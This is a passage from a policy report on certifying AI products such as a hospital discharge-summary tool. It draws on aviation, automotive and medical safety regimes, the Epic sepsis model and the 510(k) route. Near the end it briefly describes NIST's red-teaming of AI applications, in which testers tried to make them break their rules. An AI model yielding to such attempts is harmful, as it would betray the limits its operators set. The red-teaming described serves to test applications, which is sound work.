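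A simpler technique draws the smallest convex shape that encloses all the recorded points, but this shape also includes gaps without data. The team compared the two techniques on data for an experimental system that prevents mid-air collisions. They removed one region from the records of the system's vertical component and checked how often each technique wrongly accepted points from that region. The convex shape accepted 55 per cent of them and the new method accepted 4.2 per cent. When the team also gave the new method examples from the removed region, it accepted only 0.55 per cent.

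The new method was also conservative. The main aviation test used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical component and 385,925 for the horizontal one, and compared the calculated domains with the known ones. More than 99 per cent of the situations that the method classified as inside were truly inside. But with the threshold set to limit wrongful exclusions to 10 per cent, the method included only 59 per cent of the valid vertical situations in the test and 46 per cent of the horizontal ones. The 10 per cent limit applies to situations that resemble the records, which did not cover large parts of the known domains.

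Christensen and colleagues stress that the result shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. If doctors on night shifts routinely signed drafts without reading them, a domain calculated from hospital data would include this as normal operation. The method also needs conditions expressed as numbers, which is simple for the length of a patient's record but much harder for a doctor's writing style. For the discharge tool, the method would probably be most useful as an alarm that flags records unlike any in the laboratory's test set, while experts continue to decide which uses to exclude.

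### Reusing evidence about the base model

A shared platform would save more work if the three product makers could use the same test results for the base model as well as the same methods. But if they could reuse those results without conditions, a hospital might trust them even though the model behaves differently once the maker has added instructions, documents and perhaps further training. Aviation, car making and medicine have each found a way to reuse a supplier's evidence without approving the finished product in advance.

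In American aviation, a *Technical Standard Order* (TSO) is a minimum performance standard for one kind of part or equipment, such as a seat. The FAA's *Technical Standard Order Program* (2025) explains that before 1947 officials evaluated these items the same way as airframes and engines. As the industry grew, the work overwhelmed them, and they often approved the same item under different standards on different aircraft. The FAA now publishes a standard, the manufacturer certifies that its item meets the standard, and the FAA then issues an authorisation covering both design and production.

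The authorisation doesn't permit anyone to install the item. The FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)* says the applicant for installation must show that the item meets the airworthiness requirements of the particular aircraft model, and the FAA must approve the installation separately. Garmin's *GTX 33 Installation Manual*, for a transponder that replies to air traffic radar, makes installers responsible for checking that the conditions in the aircraft are within the standard.

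The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004) sets out a more detailed procedure for software suppliers. For each objective of the aviation software standard, the supplier states whether it seeks full, partial or no credit. It also lists its evidence, its assumptions about how customers will use the component, and the work it leaves to them. The company that builds the component into a system must check the assumptions, and it gets no credit for any objective that depends on a false one.

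The FAA writes an acceptance letter only after it has approved a real product containing the component, and the letter emphasises that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other. The supplier has to keep a list of the component's users and share reports of problems in service. The FAA expects even an accepted component to fall short of some objectives, and customers typically have to do the integration, timing and robustness tests themselves.

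Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) describes an early case, a speech-compression program in a Collins aircraft radio. The FAA accepted the program as reusable, but anyone who moved it to different hardware would have to requalify part of it. A language model is probably at least as sensitive to its surroundings, since a few sentences of instructions can change its answers.

The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, has a similar arrangement for a *safety element out of context*, a component that a supplier develops without knowing which vehicle it will go into. A chip maker, for instance, may not know whether its customers will use a chip for brakes or steering, so it assumes a safety level and a set of requirements. One assumption might be that a separate circuit will cut the power within 10 milliseconds if the chip stops responding. The chip maker designs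 and tests the chip on these assumptions and gives them to the customer along with the evidence. The customer then compares the assumptions with the actual vehicle. If the circuit in the vehicle needs 50 milliseconds, the customer must change the circuit, get the chip changed or show by analysis that the difference does no harm.

The base model's developer could write similar assumptions, for example that a qualified person checks every answer before it has any effect. The discharge tool satisfies this assumption, at least on paper, but the in-car assistant does not. The carmaker would have to disregard any safety claim that depended on the check and produce its own evidence.

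Suppliers may refuse to share evidence that contains trade secrets. The FDA's *master files* address this problem. A company that makes a plastic for medical devices can send the formula and test data to the FDA and give a device maker a letter authorising the agency to consult them. The device maker cites the file in its application without seeing the contents. FDA staff read the file when they review that application, and if they find a gap, they discuss the details with the supplier. The FDA doesn't approve the file itself, because data that are adequate for a plastic that touches the skin for an hour may not be adequate for an implant.

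A base model's developer could use such a file to show regulators its training data and the results of its security tests. The assumptions would have to stay outside the file so that product makers could read and check them. Similarly, under the aviation guidance, a supplier may keep source code from its customer as long as the certifying authority can inspect it, but the customer still needs the list of assumptions and remaining work.

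In the invented example, these precedents support limited reuse of test results. The three makers could claim partial credit for the base model's resistance to hostile prompts, provided they have not trained the model further or switched off the developer's filters. The discharge tool's maker could claim little or no credit for its medicine lists from a low rate of unsupported statements on news articles. Bad results are easier to reuse than good ones. If the model often misreads tables, all three makers have reason to test their products on tables. But even if it scores well on tables in general, the maintenance assistant would still need a test on torque tables.

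A chip maker can also draw on decades of experience to decide which assumptions matter. Nobody yet has a comparable list of assumptions for language models, and a base model's test results could depend on a condition that its developer never thought to write down.

### The Epic sepsis model in new hospitals

Epic's widely used sepsis model shows what can happen when hospitals rely on a developer's results. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many US hospitals, offered them the model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems, and reported an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so a model that guesses scores 0.5.

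In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They looked back at 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults admitted to their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent. The scores the model had produced before sepsis began gave an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18 per cent of stays but missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

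Timing explains part of the gap. When the Michigan team also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, within the range Epic had reported. By then doctors may already have ordered tests or antibiotics, and the model's scores can reflect the suspicions behind those orders. Epic's figure and the Michigan team's could therefore both be correct for different tasks, though Epic's was probably for the less useful one. A certificate that gave only the AUC would not have shown this difference.

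*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites tests of the first version at other hospitals, with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some of this spread is probably because researchers used different definitions of sepsis and different time windows.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. The first version used the same coefficients everywhere, but the second is trained on each hospital's own data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, much better than in Michigan, but the newer study can't show how much of the improvement came from local training.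 It still found large differences between institutions, a heavy alert burden and a low share of correct alerts, and it advised every hospital that uses the model to validate it locally.

A model with the same error rates in two hospitals can still produce a much larger share of false alerts in one of them. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other patients. On a ward where one patient in ten develops sepsis, 47 per cent of its alerts are correct, compared with 14 per cent on a ward where one in fifty does. Staff on the second ward have much more reason to ignore the alerts, so the operating conditions should include the proportion of patients who develop sepsis.

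Local training also means that a version number no longer identifies an exact model. Two hospitals running "version 2" have different models, so a certificate for one doesn't identify the other. A certifier could instead approve the training procedure and require each hospital's model to pass a set test before it is switched on. The same would apply to the discharge tool if its maker adjusted the model to each hospital's past summaries.

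### A certificate scope for the hospital tool

The scope of a certificate for the discharge tool, with invented names and numbers, might read as follows:

> This certificate covers DischargeDraft 3.2, consisting of base model M7 (version of 14 September 2026, without further training), instruction set 41 and record connector 2.8, with the settings in the annex. The product drafts discharge summaries in English for adults leaving general medical and surgical wards. It works from typed records of up to 60 pages in record system R, version 12. A doctor who has treated the patient must compare each draft with the medicines chart and sign it before the hospital sends it out. The certificate applies at Hospitals A and B, where the laboratory tested the product, and at any other hospital that passes the local test in the annex. It does not cover advice on diagnosis or treatment.

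| Clause | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Named versions and settings | A newer model under the same name, reworded instructions, or a model the maker has trained further |
| English, adults, general wards | Summaries in other languages, children, maternity and intensive care |
| Typed records of up to 60 pages in system R | Scanned or handwritten notes, the longest stays, and hospitals with another record system |
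| Check and signature by a treating doctor | Automatic sending, or a colleague signing a batch of drafts for patients they have never met |
| Hospitals A and B, or a local test | A sale to a third hospital on the strength of the first two hospitals' results |
| No advice on diagnosis or treatment | Use of the same tool as a chatbot to answer questions about doses |

Every clause makes the product harder to sell, so the maker has reason to ask for broader wording. Some exclusions also hurt patients. The 60-page limit rules out many people with long, complicated stays, whose summaries take doctors the most time to write. The maker could remove the limit by paying for tests on longer records, which is better than leaving the length out of the certificate.

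The software can enforce several of the clauses itself by rejecting scanned pages and patients under 18, and by stopping if one of the listed versions changes. The doctor's check is much harder to enforce, because the software can record that a doctor opened the medicines chart before signing, but not whether the doctor compared the doses.

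## Setting the level of risk that counts as a pass

The discharge tool's certificate still lacks a pass mark. Suppose a laboratory finds a wrong dose in 3 of every 1,000 drafts. More testing can make that figure more precise, but it can't show whether 3 in 1,000 is acceptable. That depends on how much risk patients should bear in return for quicker discharge letters. Regulators usually demand more evidence where a failure could do more harm. An *assurance level* is a grade that sets how much evidence a maker must supply. Aviation, industrial control, carmaking and medicine each have their own grades.

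### Four ways of grading failures

Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), engineers list the ways an aircraft's systems can fail, judge how severe each effect would be, and look up how often a failure of that severity is allowed to occur. Severity also determines the *design assurance level*, from A to E, which sets how rigorously the manufacturer must develop software and electronics. According to *AC 25.1309-1*, a reference article on the guidance, this is because undiscovered design errors are less tolerable where their effects would be worse.

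| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Design assurance level | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
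| Minor | Discomfort, or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

The last column gives the number of objectives in DO-178C, the aviation software standard. At level A, developers must show by testing that each condition in a branching decision can change the outcome on its own. Such tests reveal little about a language model because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training.

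The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the Concorde programme. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all systems together to cause less than one such accident per 10 million hours. It was impractical to check that total by going through each hazard, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

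The FAA has kept the one-in-a-billion figure because aircraft designed under it have had an acceptable record, but does not treat it as a goal for the accident rate. A manufacturer can't pass on the number alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The number applies only to hardware. As Pai explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on careful development.

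IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, grades the safety function instead of the failure. Engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without that function, decide how often they could tolerate one, and use the ratio to choose a safety integrity level (SIL). If a boiler without a shut-off valve would explode once in 10 years, and the tolerable rate is once in 5,000 years, the valve must reduce the risk by a factor of 500, which corresponds to SIL 2.

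| Safety integrity level | Failures when an emergency calls on the function | Dangerous failures per hour in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The draft third edition of the standard, on BSI's website, extends it to some AI software. It covers class I software, which existing safety methods can handle, and class II software if it also meets the requirements of a separate document. The underlying classification scheme also has a class III, for AI for which nobody has yet identified adequate methods. A language model that writes free text probably belongs in class III.

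The car standard, ISO 26262, takes account of whether people can avoid the harm. It combines three factors:

| Factor | Classes |
|---|---|
| Severity of harm | S1: light or moderate injuries. S2: severe injuries, survival probable. S3: fatal injuries, or survival uncertain |
| Exposure to the situation | E1: very low probability. E2: low. E3: medium. E4: high |
| Controllability | C1: simple to control. C2: normally controllable. C3: difficult or impossible to control |

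The standard's lookup table amounts to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives the strictest automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), D, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management. A potentially fatal failure can therefore get a low level if the situation is rare or drivers can usually recover.

In a study for NHTSA of systems that keep a car in the centre of its lane, analysts rated an unexpected loss of lane centring level B if they assumed the driver was paying attention and level D if they assumed the driver was not. They considered inattentive drivers because of reports that people misuse such systems. One experiment found that a distracted driver might start steering about 0.7 seconds after a warning, but other studies suggested that drivers take about 10 seconds to return their attention to the road.

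Medical classes come without failure rates. The three US device classes and the EU's four (I, IIa, IIb and III) govern only the depth of review. A separate standard for medical software, IEC 62304, has three classes based on the harm that remains possible after safeguards outside the software:

| Software safety class | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| A | No hazardous situation, or no unacceptable risk |
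| B | Unacceptable risk of an injury that is not serious |
| C | Unacceptable risk of death or serious injury |

### Why the levels do not convert

A shared platform is more complicated if it cannot translate one sector's safety levels directly into another's. Verhulst, de la Vara and colleagues (2013), in *From Safety Integrity Level to Assured Reliability and Resilience Level*, conclude that no one-to-one mapping exists. Their approximate table matches the strictest car level, D, with safety integrity level (SIL) 3 and aviation's level B, whereas other published comparisons match it with aviation's level A. Car level B also has two possible matches, SIL 2 if engineers compare the share of faults the hardware must detect and SIL 3 if they compare the permitted failure rate.

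The scales differ because a SIL describes how much a safety function must reduce a risk, while the car and aviation levels describe how serious the hazard is. The worst car hazard might kill a van full of people, and the worst aircraft hazard might kill several hundred. Verhulst and colleagues add that a train can stop when something fails, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. Trained crews and regulated infrastructure also contribute to safety in aviation, whereas carmakers have little control over where or how well people drive.

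One proposal is to add a grade for components, based partly on how a component behaves when it has a fault. It might suit a base model. If a model reliably reports that it can't find an answer, each product maker can design its product to handle that case, which is much harder when the model gives a made-up answer instead.

### Three kinds of pass mark

An absolute pass mark sets a maximum failure rate. For the discharge tool, it might be one wrong dose reaching a patient per 10,000 discharges. The limit is easy to understand and doesn't loosen when competing products are poor. But a hospital group with 500,000 discharges a year could meet it and still send 50 patients home with a wrong dose. Testing may also be unable to show that a tool meets a very low limit, and a limit much stricter than current practice could keep out a tool that would make patients safer.

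The alternative is to compare the product with a human or with existing practice, as the UN's automated driving rules do by using a competent human driver as the benchmark. For the discharge tool, the useful comparison is between doctors with the tool and doctors without it, because a doctor is supposed to check every draft. The result depends heavily on who provides the baseline. A mediocre tool could pass easily if the baseline came from an overstretched ward where doctors write summaries at the end of a double shift. A tool can also shift risk from some patients to others without this showing in the average, for instance if it reduces errors overall but increases them for patients with kidney disease.

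Regulators can also weigh benefit against risk. US rules treat a device as safe when its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks. Suppose that in 10,000 summaries the discharge tool prevents 150 omitted medicines but introduces 20 wrong doses. If a wrong dose does five times as much harm as an omission, the tool prevents more harm than it causes (150 against 100). If a wrong dose does ten times as much harm, the tool causes more than it prevents (200 against 150). A laboratory can count the omissions and wrong doses, but somebody else has to decide how much worse a wrong dose is. That decision is more contentious when much of the benefit goes to the hospital, in doctors' time saved, while patients bear the risk.

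A combination of these approaches would probably work best for the discharge tool. The regulator could set an absolute limit on errors that might kill patients and compare the tool's other errors with those of unaided doctors. The benefit-risk calculation could then help the regulator decide how strict the absolute limit should be.

### Substantial equivalence and the metal hips

The FDA's "substantial equivalence" test for medical devices, known as the 510(k) route, shows how a relative pass mark can drift. The test compares a new device with an older one, called the *predicate*. If the new device uses different technology, the maker must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness.

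The predicate may also have reached the market through equivalence to an earlier device. These chains can go back to products sold before the 1976 device law, many of which the FDA had never reviewed for safety and effectiveness. Small increases in the failure rate can add up along the chain. If each generation fails 5 per cent more often than the one before, a difference that an ordinary test could easily miss, the tenth successor will fail about 63 per cent more often than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

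DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, used the route for the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in 2005 without a clinical trial. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2013) traced its ancestry through 95 devices over more than five decades. The oldest included metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after data from the joint registry for England and Wales showed that about 13 per cent of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years. About 93,000 people worldwide had received ASR hips.

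In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, reviewed the 510(k) route at the FDA's request. It concluded that the route could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness because, under the law, clearance depends mostly on whether a device resembles an earlier one. The committee recommended replacing it with a system that combined review before sale with better surveillance afterwards. It did not claim that the devices already on the market were unsafe.

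The FDA kept the 510(k) route. Its defenders argue that most new devices are modest improvements on familiar ones, and that requiring a clinical trial for each would delay useful changes. Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calculated that more than 99 per cent of 510(k) submissions over a five-year period had not led to the most serious type of recall. Diana Zuckerman and colleagues examined 113 such recalls from 2005 to 2009 and found that 71 per cent involved devices cleared through 510(k). Both findings can be true because far more devices go through 510(k) than through full approval. Recall counts are also a poor guide to devices that fail slowly unless someone follows the patients, as the joint registry did.

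Later reforms closed some of the gaps. In 2014 the FDA told makers not to combine the intended use of one predicate with the technology of another. Since 2016 it has required full approval for metal-on-metal total hips. In 2019 it set up an optional path that lets makers of certain well-understood devices meet fixed performance criteria instead of comparing their products with a predicate. In draft guidance from 2023, it advised makers to avoid predicates with known safety problems or design-related recalls.

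Most medical AI in the United States takes this route. By mid-2025 the FDA had publicly listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, over 95 per cent of them cleared through 510(k). In 2023 Urs Muehlematter and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that more than a third of the cleared AI devices had an immediate predicate that did not use AI.

A shared platform could prevent such drift by comparing every discharge tool with the same fixed reference, such as the error rate of unaided doctors in a specified year. Comparing each tool with the last one that passed would allow the same drift.

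### Who should set the number

A second laboratory can expose a mistake in a measured error rate by repeating the test, but no test can determine what rate is acceptable. A hospital manager and a patient may accept the same measurement and still disagree about the limit because the risk affects them differently. Expertise in testing doesn't entitle anyone to settle that disagreement.

Existing regimes often mix society's judgement of what risk is acceptable with engineers' technical judgements. According to NHTSA, ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", but engineers normally assign the severity, exposure and controllability classes. Verhulst and colleagues object that these grades often rest on expert opinion, because a new type of system has no accident history. Engineers still have to say which limits are achievable and at what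 cost, but they should publish their estimates so that others can challenge them.

The medical regulator should set the limit for the discharge tool after hearing from patients, hospitals and makers, but before seeing any test results. Otherwise it may be tempted to choose a number that the leading product already meets. The maintenance assistant has no obvious regulator to set its limit. Until an aviation authority takes on the job, a laboratory could report the error rate without declaring a pass, and each repair firm would have to decide whether that rate is acceptable and take responsibility for its decision.

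### From a system target to a limit on the model

The limit applies to harm from the whole product, but developers need to know how accurate the model must be. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, derives such a requirement for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A neural network detects the sign in images from an onboard camera. The system only backs up the pilots' lookout, so a faulty warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. After dividing the permitted risk among the components and allowing for two signs per flight, Pai arrives at a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the sign detector, or one missed sign in 5,000.

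The detector examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is

P(failure) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. The result reaches the limit when p is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The network may thus miss the sign in one image in ten, although the detector may miss only one sign in 5,000.

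The independence assumption is false, as Pai acknowledges, because successive images of the same sign look similar. Suppose a network misses one image in ten, and all the misses involve signs in low sun. It meets the requirement for single images, yet the detector fails to confirm one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate. Pai defends using the assumption to set requirements but not to verify them, and insists on testing the component with realistic, correlated images. The method also leaves out false alarms, so the requirements are more lenient than they should be.

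A similar calculation works for the discharge tool. If at most one summary in 10,000 may reach a patient with a wrong dose, and doctors catch 90 per cent of wrong doses, then at most one draft in 1,000 can contain one. With ten medicines in a summary, that allows about one wrong dose in 10,000. If doctors catch only half the errors, the limit falls to about one dose in 50,000. Here, too, the errors may not be independent of the safeguard, since a plausible wrong dose is probably hard for both the model and a tired doctor to spot. The laboratory would have to plant realistic errors in drafts and count how many the doctors catch.

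### Levels for the three products

The table below gives each product a provisional level on the scale closest to its sector. Neither the aviation scale nor the automotive scale formally applies. The FAA guidance covers equipment installed on aircraft in service and excludes work in the repair shop. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electronics, and a wrong answer from a working assistant is not a malfunction of that kind.

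| Product | Failure | Provisional level | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge tool | Ten times the correct dose of a medicine | Medical software class C | Class A, if the doctor's check makes the remaining risk acceptable |
| Maintenance assistant | Wrong torque for a critical engine bolt | Aviation level B | Level A, if the same error could disable both engines |
| In-car assistant | Advice to keep driving with a red brake warning | Car level A (S3 + E1 + C3 = 7) | Ordinary quality management, if drivers can normally still stop safely (C2) |

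The letters alone could mislead a buyer, because A is the strictest level in aviation but the least strict for cars and medical software. Renaming the grades would not be enough, because they also depend on the assessor's judgement. If the assessor trusts the doctor's check, the discharge tool can move from the strictest medical class to the least strict with no change to the software.

Aircraft makers must allow for foreseeable maintenance errors, and a twin-engined aircraft can land safely on one engine. But if the maintenance assistant gives the same wrong torque to the mechanics working on each engine, the second engine no longer provides that protection. An error rate per answer would not measure this risk, so the laboratory should also check how often the assistant repeats the same mistake.

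The car level reflects how often one driver encounters the situation, regardless of how many cars use the assistant. Suppose 2 million cars have it, one driver in 1,000 asks about a red brake warning each year, and one answer in 200 wrongly advises the driver to continue. Ten drivers a year would get that advice. Aviation regulators, by contrast, account for fleet size, since they expect no catastrophic failure during the working life of all aircraft of a type.

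A shared platform should therefore report the factors that determine a risk level and let each sector set the level. For each failure, the report would give the severity, how often the situation arises, the error rate, the share of errors that users catch and the number of copies in use. This would also make it harder for a base model's developer to advertise a single safety grade, as some chip and software suppliers do when they sell components as "ASIL D". These automotive levels apply to a hazard in a particular vehicle, whereas a base model is not tied to a particular product.

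## Building tests that resemble use

A product's error rate and the share of errors its users catch both depend on how the laboratory sets up the test. The discharge tool might do well on tidy sample records and badly on a real ward, where doctors copy old notes forward and leave contradictions in the record. A doctor who knows someone has planted errors in a draft will probably find more of them than a doctor finishing a night shift. Realistic tests avoid some of these distortions, but they cost more, cover fewer situations and can put real people at risk.

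### From fixed questions to supervised use

The cheapest test is a fixed question set, or benchmark. The laboratory gives every product the same questions and checks the answers against a key, so it can repeat the test exactly and compare two versions overnight. But most benchmarks for generative AI consist of single questions, whereas a doctor may ask for several revisions of a draft. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that the biggest weakness of benchmarks is that they leave out how people interpret and act on the output.

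A simulation adds a sequence of events. In an "open loop" simulation, the laboratory runs the product on recorded events that don't react to it, such as a doctor's requests from last year. In a "closed loop" simulation, the surroundings respond to the product, so a simulated doctor might ask a follow-up question about a confusing draft. The laboratory can run thousands of variations, but the results are only as good as its model of doctors and records.

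A controlled trial puts real users in an artificial setting. Twenty doctors might check drafts about invented patients in a training room. The laboratory can put a fatal dose in a draft because no patient will receive it. However, the doctors know that someone is watching them, and nobody interrupts them to attend to a sick patient.

Supervised use involves real patients and an extra safeguard, such as a pharmacist who checks every summary. It can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a script. Dangerous situations are rare, though, and the laboratory can't repeat them on demand.

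As with test results for the base model, bad results carry over between these settings more reliably than good ones. A tool that confuses two medicines in a quiet laboratory will probably confuse them on a busy ward.

### The multi-pillar method for automated driving

Vehicle regulators have a detailed method for combining different test settings, developed by a working party of the UN vehicle forum. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes its five "pillars": virtual tests, track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer, and monitoring of vehicles in service.

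The tests start from a catalogue of scenarios. A scenario describes a situation on the road, such as a car cutting in from the next lane, without referring to the technology under test. Engineers collect scenarios from crash records, everyday driving data and expert knowledge. They select those that fall within the vehicle's operational design domain and turn them into tests by fixing details such as speeds and distances. They need both common and difficult scenarios to see how the vehicle performs across the whole domain.

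The number of possible scenarios is virtually infinite, and most databases cover only one region or country. The European project SUNRISE therefore built a common interface for searching several databases with different formats. Its successor, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how well a selection of scenarios covers the domain.

With good data on how often each scenario occurs, engineers can also estimate the overall risk:

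R = Σₛ eₛ pₛ cₛ,

where eₛ is how often scenario s occurs, pₛ is the probability that it leads to a crash, and cₛ is the harm a crash would do. Suppose cars cut in 500 times per million kilometres and one cut-in in 100,000 ends in a crash. That gives 0.005 crashes per million kilometres. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van only twice in the same distance, but the vehicle hits one in a hundred of them, the result is 0.02 crashes. The much rarer scenario causes four times as many crashes, and they are likely to be worse.

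The table shows how the pillars compensate for each other's weaknesses.

| Pillar | What it adds | Main gap | What helps to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual tests | Thousands of variations, including crashes, at no danger to anyone | Errors in the models of sensors, vehicles and people | Track and road tests |
| Track tests | The real vehicle in a controlled situation | Few scenarios, with dummies in place of people | Virtual tests for more variations, road tests for real traffic |
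| Road tests | Real traffic and unscripted events | Dangerous events are rare and hard to repeat | Virtual and track tests |
| Audit | Evidence of how the company finds hazards and controls changes | A careful company can still build an unsafe vehicle | All three kinds of test |
| In-service monitoring | Rare events across the whole fleet | Evidence may come only after someone is hurt | Everything done before sale |

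The European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles, first issued in 2022, gives examples of track tests. In one, the car in front swerves, revealing a stationary car, a motorcycle or a pedestrian, and the automated vehicle has to avoid a collision. In another, a pedestrian emerges at 5 km/h from behind an obstruction in a car park.

The pillars are not fully independent, because virtual and track tests draw on the same catalogue and will both miss a scenario that nobody has recorded. Road tests or monitoring may reveal it later. Under the EU rules, a manufacturer that modifies its system to correct a serious new safety problem must report any scenario it had not anticipated. That scenario can then be added to the catalogue.

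### Validating a simulator

A virtual test can give a false pass if the simulator is wrong. The EU regulation therefore requires manufacturers to show that a simulator is credible before relying on it. They first state its purpose, assumptions and limits, then check the code for logical flaws and the calculations for numerical errors. In a sensitivity analysis, they change the inputs slightly to see which affect the results most.

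In the main step, engineers run the same scenarios in the simulator and with real equipment, then compare measures such as positions, speeds and when braking begins. The manufacturer must set and justify the required accuracy, estimate how uncertainty in the inputs and the model affects the results, and add a safety margin if necessary.

Suppose a simulated car stops from 80 km/h on a wet road in 41 metres, but the real car needs 44. If the simulated car stops 2 metres short of a pedestrian, the real one would hit them. The manufacturer could correct the model or require the simulated car to stop more than 3 metres short.

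The assessment ends by defining the conditions in which engineers may use the simulator. The manufacturer must keep every version of the simulator that produced data for certification and be able to exactly reproduce simulations with random elements. The approval authority reviews the documents and may run its own physical tests.

The equivalent for the discharge tool would be a set of synthetic patient records and a language model that plays the doctor. The laboratory could run the tool on these records and on real ones with patients' names removed. If the tool omitted 1 per cent of medicines from the synthetic records and 4 per cent from the real ones, the synthetic records would be too easy. If the difference appeared only in records of more than 40 pages, the laboratory could still use synthetic records for shorter ones.

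The simulated doctor would be much harder to validate. A language model doesn't get tired, and if it shares the tool's base model, it may overlook the tool's mistakes. The simulated doctor would mainly be useful for generating varied requests, and evidence on how many errors doctors catch would have to come from real doctors.

### The UN rules in December 2026

The UN forum's rules for automated driving, adopted on 24 June 2026, are based on the multi-pillar method. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) explains that the forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements, from 1958 and 1998.

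Governments can still reject the type-approval version, which falls under the 1958 agreement. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but the United Nations notice allows objections until the end of January 2027, so the regulation, provisionally numbered 185, can't take effect before then.

The United States, China and Canada take part through the 1998 agreement. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which reproduces the forum's session reports, lists 12 parties that voted for the rules under this agreement, including those three countries and the EU. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The vote did not change national law, but according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the rules and must explain in writing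 if it decides it cannot.

In a session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a co-chair of the expert group explains that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, monitoring and *safety case* than on strict test methods. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for its intended use. The rules do not set out a driving test with a fixed pass mark. This lets manufacturers test new designs in suitable ways, but each authority must rely more on its own judgement.

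That judgement is easier for a specific requirement, such as a minimum following distance, than for a general requirement to avoid reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. Op den Camp and de Gelder note that somebody still has to turn the comparison with a competent driver into numbers. In one proposed method, expert assessors rate how well people drive, and engineers use the ratings to define acceptable behaviour. So far its developers have demonstrated it only for keeping a distance from the car ahead on motorways.

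### NIST's three levels of testing

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement institute, has tried a similar combination for AI applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application did one or more of three harmless tasks that stood in for more serious risks. The first was to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, which represented protecting private or dangerous information. The second was to plan meals that respected the user's diet, and the third was to plan travel without making confident false statements.

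NIST tested the applications at three levels. *Model testing* used a fixed set of three to eight prompts for each task. The meal prompts, for example, asked for hamburgers and hot dogs and then introduced a nut allergy or coeliac disease. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application break its rules, for instance by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In *field testing*, people used the applications for their own purposes and then filled in a questionnaire.

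Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations. NIST (2025) combined their labels with the testers' answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published three examples:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
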